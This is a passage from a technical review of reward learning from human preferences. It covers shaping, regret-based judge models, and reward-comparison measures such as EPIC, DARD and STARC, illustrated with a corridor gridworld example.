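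A reward model can add something like shaping that the labels did not contain. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained with 1,400 synthetic labels did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, because the model gives positive rewards to behaviour that is usually followed by high rewards. For example, if every successful clip in the corridor shows the moves from B to C and from C to G, the model may give each move a reward of 0.5 instead of giving a reward of 1 to the second move only.

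This extra reward may help the agent find the goal. But unless the model also learns to penalise the move from C to B, the agent does best by moving between B and C forever, as with the earlier bonus for steps to the right. Comparisons that include clips of the loop would correct the mistake, which is one reason to keep collecting labels as the agent's behaviour changes. When Christiano and colleagues collected labels only at the start of training, agents sometimes learned odd behaviour, such as endless rallies in Pong that avoided losing points but never scored any.

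### Is a random potential harder to learn?

With unlimited data and a separate entry for every move, a reward model learns any potential exactly. A neural network with limited data would probably learn an informative potential more easily than a random one. Distance to the goal changes by one with each step, so a network that has learned the pattern in part of a long corridor can extend it to the rest. A random potential has no such pattern, so with 100 states before the goal, the network would have to learn 100 unrelated values, and generalizing from one state to the next would introduce errors.

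An imperfectly learned random potential could therefore do more harm than a fully learned one. If the network smooths out some of the differences between neighbouring states, the rewards it produces may no longer cancel. The potential's size matters as well as its irregularity. Our random potential differs by up to 4 between neighbouring states, while the informative one differs by 1. Multiplying the random potential by 0.1 would make many of the errors described above much smaller, but the network would still have to learn 100 unrelated values.

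A direct test would train the same network on labels from an informative potential and from a random potential of similar size, but none of the studies cited in this section did this. The closest experiment is in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (Jenner and Gleave, 2022), which trained reward models for Mountain Car on noisy synthetic comparisons of fragments. One set of labels came from the true reward and another from the same reward shaped with the optimal value function, which is an informative potential. Jenner and Gleave also used random shaping, but added it to hand-written grid-world rewards, so no network had to learn it from comparisons.

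## When people's judgements reward progress

So far, the judges have judged each fragment by the reward inside it, but people often judge how well the agent is doing. Suppose one fragment shows a car speeding towards a wall, and another shows a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has lost no reward yet, so a judge who adds up rewards prefers the first fragment, but most people would probably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues use this example in their 2022 paper to argue that people also consider where a fragment starts and ends, and whether the agent made good decisions.

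### The regret model

Their alternative model replaces a fragment's partial return with its regret, the sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) over its moves. The judge prefers the first fragment with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)).

A fragment that contains only optimal moves has a regret of zero, the lowest possible. In a deterministic task without discounting, the values of the states in between cancel, which leaves

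−regret = partial return + V\*(last state) − V\*(first state).

The judge therefore credits progress as well as reward, and measures progress by V\*. The table shows how often each of two judges would prefer the first move in each pair of corridor moves, with γ = 0.9.

| Comparison | Judge who goes by partial return | Judge who goes by regret |
|---|---|---|
| A to B, or B to A | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| C to G, or C to B | 0.73 | 0.55 |
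| C to G, or A to B | 0.73 | 0.5 |

In the last row, the second judge sees two correct decisions and has no reason to prefer the one that reaches the goal.

If outcomes are random, regret measures the decision and ignores luck. In the earlier coin gamble, a judge who goes by regret ranks winning and losing equally, because both follow from the decision to gamble. Both rank above the safe action if winning gives 11, and below it if winning gives 9. The judge's choices therefore show whether the agent should gamble, even if the judge never makes mistakes. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind determine the optimal policies, because the fragments with the lowest regret are exactly those made up of optimal moves.

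Learning a reward with this model, however, requires the optimal values for every candidate reward considered during training. Knox and colleagues approximate these values using a fixed set of policies. The partial-return model doesn't need them, so it remains attractive even if it describes judges less well.

### How well the model describes people

Knox and colleagues compared the two models on 1,812 judgements from 50 people. The subjects first learned to drive a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid, where reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and most moves lost a small amount. They then compared pairs of short fragments.

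The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 57%, 54% and 50% for the answer a person actually gave. Knox and colleagues also found that, among pairs of fragments with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the fragment that led to a larger gain in state value, so partial return alone cannot explain their choices.

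The regret model also led to better policies when data were scarce. With about 18 to 90 judgements, it produced near-optimal policies more often than the partial-return model did. With 180 or more, both models always produced them. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the judgements specifically to help the partial-return model, which without them performed worse than a random policy.

The difference in loss is small, and neither model predicts individual answers well. The subjects also judged only one task, after the researchers had taught them its rewards. The study therefore supports regret as the better of two rough approximations.

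### Mistaking the optimal advantage for a reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, ask what happens if judges go by regret but an engineer fits the usual partial-return model. The partial-return model adds up each move's reward, the regret model adds up each move's optimal advantage, and both put the totals into the same logistic formula. The engineer's loss depends only on how well the totals predict the judges' choices, so the fitted function approaches the optimal advantage. The engineer then uses that function as a reward.

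This function equals the true reward shaped with the ideal potential, Φ = V\*. In the corridor, it gives 0 for every move to the right and a negative number for every other move, such as −0.081 for bumping into the wall. An inverse reinforcement learner that assumes moving right earns 0 arrives at the same numbers, and these numbers fail in the same way if somebody later reverses the controls.

When judges compare by regret, the fitted reward always includes shaping by V\*, even if the judge's own reward already includes some other potential. Potential-based shaping doesn't change regret, so it doesn't change the judge's answers. Regret-based comparisons, like demonstrations, therefore don't reveal that other potential. If a judge instead measures progress by something simpler, such as distance to the goal, the fitted reward includes that potential, as it did for the judges in the previous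 section.

If the fit is exact, an agent trained on the optimal advantage learns an optimal policy for the original task, as with any correct shaping. With the optimal advantage, this holds even if the agent's discount factor differs from the one used for the shaping. The best reward in every state is zero, so always taking a zero-reward move is optimal for any discount factor. An agent trained on these rewards with γ = 0.99 still walks to G, whereas shaping with the informative potential for γ = 0.9 made such an agent stay at the wall.

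The agent doesn't need reinforcement learning, because it can choose the move with the highest fitted value in each state. Knox and colleagues recommend this greedy method if judges base their judgements on regret.

### An offset can keep the agent from finishing

Some errors in a fitted function matter only if the engineer uses it as a reward. An error that raises or lowers all the values in a state by the same amount doesn't change the greedy agent's choice, but it can mislead an agent that adds up rewards over time. An error that changes which action has the highest value in a state harms the greedy agent too.

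The constant that comparisons of equal-length fragments leave undetermined is an error of this kind. Suppose the fitted function in the corridor is 0.2 too high everywhere. Bumping into the wall then earns −0.081 + 0.2 = 0.119 each time, so staying at A for ever earns

0.119 / (1 − 0.9) = 1.19,

while walking to the goal earns

0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.81 × 0.2 ≈ 0.54.

The agent stays at A. A greedy agent would still move right, since 0.2 is more than 0.119.

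The earlier limit of about 0.11 on a harmless offset is (1 − γ)/γ for γ = 0.9. The limit falls to about 0.01 for γ = 0.99 and shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so an agent that discounts future rewards only slightly is very sensitive to the offset.

A negative offset does no harm here because it makes the agent hurry to the goal. It would be harmful if G were a pit that cost 1 to enter. The optimal policy would stay out of G forever, and every move except entering the pit would have an optimal advantage of 0. With an offset of −0.2, staying out forever would earn −2 and entering from C would earn −1.2, so the agent would enter the pit.

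An engineer could subtract the highest fitted value in each state from all the values in that state, so that the best action always earns zero. When Knox and colleagues did this in 90 small gridworlds, they found no difference between the greedy agent and the agent trained on the fitted function. They still advise against the correction, because people might judge by partial return after all. If the fitted function were the corridor's true reward, the correction would give 0 for both moves at A and B, and the agent would have no reason to leave the wall.

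A safer remedy, described earlier, is to extend some fragments past the end of the episode with zero-reward steps, so that the comparisons provide evidence against an offset.

### Gridworld tests

Knox and colleagues tested this remedy with synthetic regret-based labels in 30 random gridworlds, using fragments of three moves. Including the extra steps brought the highest fitted value in each state closer to zero, especially with more comparisons, but not all the way. Agents that trained on the fitted function performed poorly without these steps, which made much less difference to the greedy agents.

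The remaining errors can still favour ending an episode or continuing it. Knox and colleagues proposed that which one they favour depends on loops, which are fragments that start and end in the same state. Without discounting, if any loop has a positive total under the fitted function, the agent can earn an unlimited amount by repeating it, so it never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the agent finishes to avoid an unlimited loss. An agent trained on the fitted function should therefore do worse than the greedy agent when this bias is wrong for the task, and may do better when it is right.

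They checked this in 1,080 runs, testing each of 90 gridworlds with every combination of comparison count (10, 100 or 1,000), fragment length (one or two moves) and label type (noisy or noise-free). The two agents performed equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the 75 runs with a difference, 73 fitted the hypothesis. In the other two, both agents were near-optimal and the difference was small.

The agreement is strong, but the gridworlds had at most ten cells, and the hypothesis came from an analysis of 90 small gridworlds, apparently the same ones. An engineer also can't use the hypothesis to predict which way the bias will go, because nobody has worked out what determines the sign of the best loop's total.

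The shaping can help when the fit is good. In 100 gridworlds, Knox and colleagues fitted the function to 100,000 noise-free comparisons and then trained Q-learning agents on it. The agents learned faster than with the true reward, but slower than with the exact optimal advantage. However, the set-up favoured the fitted function. Knox and colleagues tuned the learning settings on fitted functions, and they started all Q-values at zero, which is the correct value for the best action when the reward is the optimal advantage. Zero may suit the true reward less well, as the earlier experiments on starting values showed.

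### A different reading of language-model training

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to chat assistants. In a conversation, the state is everything written so far and an action is a whole response. Judges compare single responses, so each fragment is one step long. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring responses as if the conversation ended after each one, which amounts to setting γ to 0. This choice is hard to justify under the partial-return model, because a response affects the rest of the conversation.

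The choice makes sense if judges go by regret. The reward model's score is then an estimate of the response's optimal advantage, which already accounts for later turns. Choosing the response with the highest score is correct for any discount factor. The developers' code stays the same and only its interpretation changes. (How the assistant writes a response word by word is a separate problem.)

This reading is consistent with the success of such training, but Knox and colleagues did not test it on language models. Judges would also have to know how the best possible assistant would continue the conversation and how the user would reply, which is difficult. Knox and colleagues' evidence that people judge by regret comes from a delivery game, where the consequences of a move are much easier to see.

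This reading also does not justify adding up the scores over a conversation. If judges only compare responses to the same prompt, a different offset can be added to each prompt's scores without changing the comparisons. A total over several turns could then reward the assistant for prolonging the conversation or for steering it towards prompts with high offsets. Knox and colleagues warn against treating their results as a reason to trust the partial-return model, because a bias towards or against ending an episode often remains.

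### Feedback that depends on the agent's current policy

The regret model compares the agent with an optimal one, but people may compare it with its own recent behaviour. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues asked people to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain cells. The trainers gave feedback after every step on a scale from −50 to 50. In the first two episodes, the dog crossed the forbidden cells, took a safe detour, or took the best route, depending on the trainer's group. In the third episode, every dog took the detour.

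The first step of that third episode was identical for all groups, so someone judging by regret would have rated it the same in each. Instead, the average rating was +9.8 from people whose dog had behaved badly before, −18.3 from those whose dog had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 from those whose dog had taken the best route. Only the first group differed significantly from the others, so people seem to have rewarded improvement.

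MacGlashan and colleagues therefore model feedback as the advantage of an action over the agent's current policy π, which is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). An agent that chooses every move in the corridor by coin toss would receive 0.26 for moving right at C. Once it always moves right, the same move would receive 0. This fits earlier studies, which observed that people give less feedback as an agent improves, although fatigue could also explain that.

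For any fixed policy in a deterministic task, this feedback equals the true reward shaped with V^π, so it preserves the optimal policies. Problems arise when a reward model combines feedback on different policies. Suppose the agent at first moves left at A and B and right at C. The values of B and C under this policy are 0 and 1, so moving from B to C receives 0.9 and moving back receives −1. The discounted total for the round trip is zero.

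Now suppose the judge rates the move from B to C at this stage, but rates the moves at C only after the agent has learned the optimal policy. The agent then receives −0.19 for moving from C to B and 0 for entering G. A round trip from B earns 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.19 ≈ 0.73, and repeating it forever earns about 3.84, compared with 0.9 for going to the goal. An agent trained on these ratings would never reach the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which treating human feedback as a reward often led to such cycles.

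Their algorithm, COACH, uses each rating directly to make the action just taken more or less likely, rather than adding up feedback in this way. It converges to a locally optimal policy if the ratings equal the current policy's advantage. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves convergence for an episodic version. But according to the survey *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019), tests with synthetic feedback showed that the convergence of such algorithms depends critically on getting the kind of feedback they assume.

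### Changing the model or instructing the judge

In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) object that judges may not know the optimal policy, so they can't estimate regret. They propose that judges add the reward within a fragment to the return they expect afterwards if the agent keeps behaving as it has been. This is easier for the judge, but the model leaves out the value of the starting state. Suppose an agent in the corridor normally walks straight to G. One clip shows it moving from A to B, another shows it retreating from C to B, and both end as it starts to move right. The model predicts no preference between them, although the second clip contains a mistake.

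Their algorithm updates the policy directly from estimated differences between fragments, so it never fits a reward that could contain shaping. Short fragments make it rely on the judge's forecast, while long ones allow fewer comparisons in the same viewing time. In a simulated running task, the best fragment length increased with the number of steps the judge could view. But a program supplied all the preferences, using the actual return after each fragment as the forecast, so the experiments don't show that people judge this way.

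In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change people's judgements instead of the preference model. They first showed people each fragment's partial return or regret in the delivery game, with about 40 people per group. Both displays significantly shifted people's choices towards the quantity shown. This method isn't practical, because computing either quantity requires the true reward.

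Training judges is more practical. Groups of ten learned to calculate either partial return or regret, and both kinds of training worked when the judges stayed in the same game. When they moved to a new game with different rewards, training in partial return still had an effect, but training in regret did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. Regret training also had less room for improvement, since even untrained judges in the new game fitted the regret model better than judges trained in partial return fitted the partial return model.

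The simplest intervention changed only the question, with nine people per group. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved judgements significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect on conformity to regret. In a version of the game with random teleports, a question meant to draw attention to expected outcomes, including luck, moved judgements significantly towards regret.

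An engineer who wants a reward without V\* in it could therefore ask judges about immediate outcomes, but judgements that fit the assumed model more closely don't always lead to a better reward. In the original game, training judges in partial return made their choices fit that model much better, yet the rewards learned from their choices led to good policies less often than the rewards learned from untrained judges' choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguities of partial return.

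## Separating shaping from error in a learned reward

Suppose an engineer has trained two reward models for the corridor. The first gives −2.9 for moving from A to B and −2 for entering G. The second gives 0.5 for each step to the right and 1.5 for entering G. The first is the true reward plus shaping from the random potential, and it leads an agent to the goal. The second contains the task-changing bonus that keeps an agent moving between B and C forever, even though its values look more sensible. Comparing a learned reward's values with the true ones is therefore a poor way to judge whether it is safe to use.

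Researchers usually test a learned reward by training an agent on it and watching what the agent does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that the agent may do badly because training went wrong, even though the reward was right, or do well by luck when the reward was wrong. For example, if a user prefers outcome X to Y and Y to Z, but the model has learned to prefer X to Z and Z to Y, the agent will still choose X. The mistake shows only when X becomes unavailable and the agent picks Z, the worst outcome. Gleave and colleagues therefore compare reward functions directly, using Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which removes any potential-based shaping from both rewards and then measures how well they agree.

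### Removing the potential

The first step is a canonicalisation. Each transition's reward is adjusted using average rewards from the states at either end:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')].

The capital letters are random draws. A is a random action, and S and S' are states drawn independently of each other, so S' need not be a state that the agent could reach from S. If M(s) stands for the average reward for leaving state s in this way, and M̄ for the average of M over all states, the formula becomes

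C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γM(s') − M(s) − γM̄.

Adding a potential Φ with average Φ̄ over the states changes the reward for the transition by γΦ(s') − Φ(s) and changes M(s) by γΦ̄ − Φ(s). In the formula, the −Φ(s) in the reward cancels the +Φ(s) from −M(s), and the γΦ(s') in the reward cancels the −γΦ(s') from γM(s'). The remaining terms contain only Φ̄ and also cancel, so the canonical reward is the same for every potential.

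To apply this to the corridor, we need rewards for transitions the agent can never make, such as from A directly to G. We assign a reward of 1 to any transition into G from another state and 0 to all others, and we draw the four states with equal probability. The averages M are as follows.

| State | M, true reward | M, informative potential | M, random potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 1.9 | −0.85 |
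| B | 0.25 | 0.9 | 2.15 |
| C | 0.25 | −0.1 | −1.85 |
| G | 0 | −1.35 | 0.9 |

For the move from A to B, the canonical reward is

0 + 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.9 × 0.1875 ≈ −0.19

under the true reward. With the informative potential it is

1.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1.9 − 0.9 × 0.3375 ≈ −0.19,

and the random potential also gives −0.19. For all three rewards, the move into G has a canonical reward of 0.58 and the other five moves have −0.19. The random potential's large negative numbers have disappeared, and reaching the goal again stands out as the only thing that matters.

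### Measuring what remains

The second step compares the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions, which Gleave and colleagues call the coverage distribution. If ρ is the Pearson correlation between the two sets of numbers, the distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2).

This Pearson distance is 0 for perfectly correlated rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. It ignores positive scaling, so a goal reward of 5 is at distance 0 from a goal reward of 1.

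It also ignores constants added to the reward. This is correct for tasks that never end, which Gleave and colleagues assume. In an episodic task, however, it fails to detect the kind of offset that kept an agent at the wall in earlier examples.

Gleave and colleagues illustrate the measure on a 3-by-3 grid. A sparse reward and a rescaled, shaped version of it look quite different but have a distance of 0. Two other rewards, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policies if moves always succeed, but their distance is 0.27. On a slippery grid, a detour to avoid falling into a cell with a penalty of 4 is worthwhile under Cliff but not under Path. Watching a trained agent on the non-slippery grid would not reveal this difference.

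The distance also limits how much can go wrong. Let an agent follow the policy that is optimal for a learned reward instead of the one that is optimal for the true reward R. The true return it loses is at most

16K‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is a coverage constant. At every time step, and for every transition, K times the transition's probability in the sample must be at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition. If one of the policies uses a transition that the sample leaves out, no K is large enough and the bound does not apply.

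The bound holds for any transition probabilities, including those of untested environments, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.9 and ‖R‖₂ = 1, it permits a loss of 160 times the distance even when K is 1, its lowest possible value. Sampling uniformly over all conceivable transitions guarantees only that K is at most the number of states squared times the number of actions, which is 32 in the corridor. With K = 32, a distance of 0.01 permits a loss of about 51 in a task where the best return is 1. In practice, the bound mainly shows that the loss shrinks to zero as the distance does.

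### Results for learned rewards

The main experiment used a simulated maze in which a point must go around a wall to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models with labels or demonstrations generated from the true reward. One model learned by regression on the rewards, and one learned from comparisons of trajectories. The other two learned from demonstrations using AIRL, one with actions as an input and one without. They then trained nine agents from scratch on each reward, in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

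A fifth reward, Mirage, was designed to mislead. It equalled the true reward except near a spot on the far side of the wall, where it was higher than at the goal. The table gives the EPIC distance from the true reward for two coverage distributions, one from an agent moving at random and one that mixed random and expert behaviour.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, mixed | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
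|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned models, distance separates good rewards from bad ones in both mazes. The changed maze is the harder test, because a policy learned in the original one runs straight into the moved wall. (The model trained on comparisons even produced a better return there than the true reward. An optimal policy for the true reward cannot be beaten, so the difference must come from how training went.)

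The AIRL results differ from those of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only reward did transfer to a changed maze of this design. In the original maze, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards did well, with true returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but agents trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only on the transitions the first policies made. If so, the new agents failed because the rewards were wrong where AIRL had little data, and canonicalisation could not remove that error.

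Mirage illustrates the coverage condition. An agent moving at random rarely finds the false goal, so the distance under random coverage was 0.017, lower than for any learned model. Under expert coverage, the distance was 0.00005. The distance revealed the fault only under the mixture, whose trajectories often got around the wall and then strayed.

Gleave and colleagues also tried two simpler measures. The first correlates the returns of whole episodes. A potential that differs between starting states affects this measure, as it affects judges who compare whole trajectories, and the measure gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. The second searches for the potential and scale that bring one reward closest to the other. The search did not find the exact match and gave a distance of 0.58 for the same pair. The full set of comparisons took 31 hours. EPIC gave a distance of less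 than 0.001 for the pair and took under two hours for the full set.

### Transitions that never happen

EPIC's averages include jumps between unrelated states. A reward written as a formula has a sensible value for such jumps, but a learned reward may not. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. No such transition occurs in the training data, so the network's output for it is arbitrary.

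The effect can be large. Suppose a reward model for the corridor is exactly right on all six possible moves but gives 9 instead of 1 for the impossible jump from A to G. This error raises M(A) from 0.25 to 2.25, which distorts the canonical reward of every move to or from A. With the six possible moves as the coverage distribution, the EPIC distance is 0.60, even though the model would train an agent perfectly.

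Wulfe and colleagues' alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment to choose the next states in the averages:

C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S'') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S', A, S'')].

Here S' is a state that the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one that it could reach from s'. The potential still cancels, and the second step again computes the Pearson distance.

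"Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions" tests DARD in two simulated environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal past moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. One reward model was trained by regression on a reward that already contained shaping based on the distance to the goal, which directly tests whether a network learns an informative potential. The table also includes the plain Pearson distance, without canonicalisation. All distances are measured from the true reward, with coverage from random actions, and averaged over five runs.

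| Environment and reward | Plain distance | EPIC | DARD | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing Balls, shaped by hand | 0.642 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, regression on shaped reward | 0.642 | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 |
| Bouncing Balls, comparisons | 0.668 | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 |
| Reacher, shaped by hand | 0.369 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 78.4 |
| Reacher, regression on shaped reward | 0.371 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
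| Reacher, comparisons | 0.370 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, the regression model was as far from the true reward as the hand-shaped reward was, but DARD reduced the model's distance from 0.642 to 0.028. The model had therefore learned the potential, and almost all of its apparent disagreement with the true reward was shaping. EPIC could not show this because the model's outputs were unreliable for impossible jumps between states. When Wulfe and colleagues trained another regression model on random pairs of states, which included such jumps, the EPIC distance fell to 0.014.

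In Reacher, EPIC ranked the comparison model above the regression model, although agents trained on the comparison model got less than half the return. DARD ranked the two correctly, but its distances of 0.050 and 0.064 did not indicate how much the returns would differ. The comparison models also provide little evidence about whether networks learn shaping from comparisons, because Wulfe and colleagues write in the text that the labels came from the true return, but in the caption of their results table that they fitted the learned models to the shaped reward.

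DARD works poorly when all the transitions near a given one have almost the same reward, because the averages then subtract nearly everything and leave mostly noise. In the maze from the EPIC experiments, a well-fitted regression model had a DARD distance of 0.195 and an EPIC distance of 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, so that neighbouring rewards differed more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016.

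The last term in DARD's formula can also pair states that no single move connects. For the corridor's move from B to C, S' is A or C and S'' is B or G, so DARD still uses the reward for jumping from A to G. The faulty model above has a DARD distance of 0.67, slightly worse than its EPIC distance. DARD would do better in a longer corridor, because it never uses jumps of more than three cells, whereas EPIC uses jumps of any length.

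*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) considers the related problem of having rewards only for the transitions in a data set. A 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions between states, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. If EPIC's averages use only the available transitions, each state's average covers a different set of next states, and the potential no longer cancels. In the corridor, if the averages cover only the possible moves, the adjusted rewards for moving to B from A and from C differ by 0.5 under the true reward but by 1.85 when the informative potential is added.

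Nyanhongo and colleagues' Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance adds more averages to the canonicalisation so that it tolerates such gaps. They tested it in seven domains, including the strategy game StarCraft II and the medical data set MIMIC-IV. In one application, a program used the distances to identify which agent a reward inferred from behaviour belonged to. They report that their measure scored rewards from the same agent as more alike, and rewards from different agents as less alike, than earlier measures did.

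### Distances that track the lost return

A good distance between rewards should be small exactly when it is safe to replace one with the other. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) argue in *STARC* that EPIC falls short in both directions. EPIC's bound on the lost return depends on the size of the reward, but it should depend on the gap in return between the best and worst policies. A reward of a million for an impossible transition increases the reward's size without changing that gap. EPIC can also assign a large distance to two rewards that rank all policies identically.

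Their STARC measures (for Standardised Reward Comparison) remove redistribution among successor states as well as shaping. One version picks any fixed policy π, such as choosing actions at random, and uses

C(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V^π(s) + γV^π(S')],

where S' is a state that the action really leads to, and V^π is the value function of π under the reward in question. Shaping lowers V^π(s) by Φ(s), so the potential cancels, and averaging over S' removes redistribution. The result is the advantage of each action over π, like the feedback in MacGlashan and colleagues' model. STARC then rescales both canonical rewards to the same size and measures the distance between them.

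Skalse and colleagues prove a bound on the true return lost by switching from one policy to another that the learned reward ranks at least as high. The loss is at most a constant times the STARC distance times the gap between the best and worst true returns. This holds for any such pair of policies, so it applies to a half-trained agent too. They also prove a matching lower bound, where the loss for some such pair is at least another constant times the same product. Any other distance with both properties can differ from STARC only by a bounded factor.

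The corridor shows how much the choice of measure matters. In the table, EPIC again uses the six possible moves as its coverage distribution, and the bonuses also apply to impossible jumps to the right. For STARC, π chooses each move by coin toss, and the distances are halved to run from 0 to 1, like EPIC's.

| Learned reward | EPIC | STARC | Does a trained agent reach G? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus either potential | 0 | 0 | Yes |
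| Wrong only for the impossible jump from A to G | 0.60 | 0 | Yes |
| Bonus of 0.2 for each step right | 0.09 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Bonus of 0.5 for each step right | 0.19 | 0.72 | No |
| Optimal advantage, as a reward for pressing "left" or "right" | 0.34 | 0 | Yes, unless the controls change |

The one reward that keeps the agent from ever finishing has a smaller EPIC distance from the true reward than two rewards that work. Its STARC distance is by far the largest, because the bonus reverses the order of the two actions at C. EPIC does better in the last row, however. That reward fails when somebody reverses the controls at A and B, but its STARC distance doesn't reflect this because it is calculated only for the current environment. An engineer who expects changes would have to recompute the STARC distance for each new environment.

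Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random MDPs with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with the true return lost was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the STARC version above. Changing how the STARC version calculates size and distance raised its correlation to 0.873. One such change to EPIC lowered its correlation to 0.052, so these details can matter more than the canonicalisation.

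STARC is harder to calculate in large environments, where a neural network has to estimate V^π. Nyanhongo and colleagues object that this estimation uses much of the computation that a direct comparison was supposed to save. The estimates can also be poor. In Reacher, Skalse and colleagues compared the true reward with a randomly shaped copy of it. The correct distance is 0, but the estimate was about 0.90 on a scale where exact opposites are 2 apart. They attribute the error to summing absolute values, which makes all noise count as positive.

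The ranking was still correct. A reward with a second, false target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the negated reward 1.71. But an engineer who got 0.90 for a learned reward could not have told whether it was shaped or wrong. In practice, random potentials are therefore still hard to distinguish from errors, even with a measure that in theory removes them exactly.

### Tests without a true reward

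All these distances require a second reward to compare with, but people usually learn rewards when they don't have the true one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing several learned models with each other, reasoning that models trained by different methods are more likely to be right if they agree. Another option is to inspect the learned reward itself.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) tried this in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* on networks trained by regression on the true reward, using transitions from an expert agent. In one grid world, the goal was in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching and covering it. A saliency map, which shows how strongly the output changes with a small change in each pixel, suggested that the network did not use the image from before the move and so could not detect whether the agent had just covered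 a goal.

Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network returned 1 whenever no goal was visible after the move, and tested this with images they had made by hand. The output was close to 1 when they removed the goal, close to 0 when they showed two goals with the agent on one of them, and a large negative number when they showed many goals.

This is an error that no potential could account for. But agents trained on the network's output did almost as well as agents trained on the true reward, even in a new grid world with goals in both corners. In that grid world, the network's output was about 0 at a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, so reaching a goal was still the best thing to do. Michaud and colleagues point out that the same reward would fail badly if the grid contained an object that deleted all the goals, because the agent would head for that object.

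In the Atari game Seaquest, the network responded most to the score display, which changes when the player scores. In Breakout, where the display changes one step later, the network responded mainly to the ball. Removing the score from the screen made the Seaquest network's outputs much noisier, but agents trained on those outputs still scored 540, compared with 712 when the display was present. Agents trained on the true reward scored 934 and 1,746.

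Saliency maps revealed real flaws but could not be used to predict which ones would matter. They treat every change in the output alike, although multiplying all rewards by 100 leaves the best behaviour unchanged, while swapping the two highest may change it. Shaping adds to this problem because the output of a reward model that contains a potential will also vary with whatever the potential depends on.

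### Searching for the simplest equivalent reward

Jenner and Gleave remove the shaping from a learned reward before inspecting it. Their method, reward preprocessing, searches for a potential whose shaping term makes the learned reward as simple as possible when added to it. The result has the same optimal policies as the learned reward in any environment, so any fault that remains is likely to be in what the model has learned about the task.

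Simplicity was measured in two ways. The first measure, which favours sparse rewards, is the mean absolute reward over many transitions. The second, which favours smooth rewards, is the mean absolute difference between consecutive rewards. Each measure also had a logarithmic version, which replaces an absolute value x with log(1 + x). Gradient descent adjusts the potential to minimise the chosen measure. This requires only the reward model's outputs, so the model can be of any kind.

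The simplest equivalent reward is not always the true one. In the corridor, the absolute rewards for the six moves add up to 1 under the true reward, 6.1 with the informative potential and 15.5 with the random one. The ideal potential, Φ = V\*, gives only 0.44, the lowest total possible if the potential of G stays at zero, so the search would return the optimal advantages instead of the true reward. This is less likely in a large grid, because there are many more wrong moves to penalise and still only a few moves that enter the goal.

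Jenner and Gleave first tested the method on hand-written rewards in a 10-by-10 grid. One reward gave 1 at a goal square in the corner and 0 elsewhere, and another encouraged the agent to follow a diagonal path to the goal. They made three shaped versions of each, using the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance and a random potential. The shaped rewards were hard to read, especially the random version. In every case, the search recovered something close to the original, and the choice of measure made little difference. The potential had a separate value for each state, so it could represent any shaping exactly.

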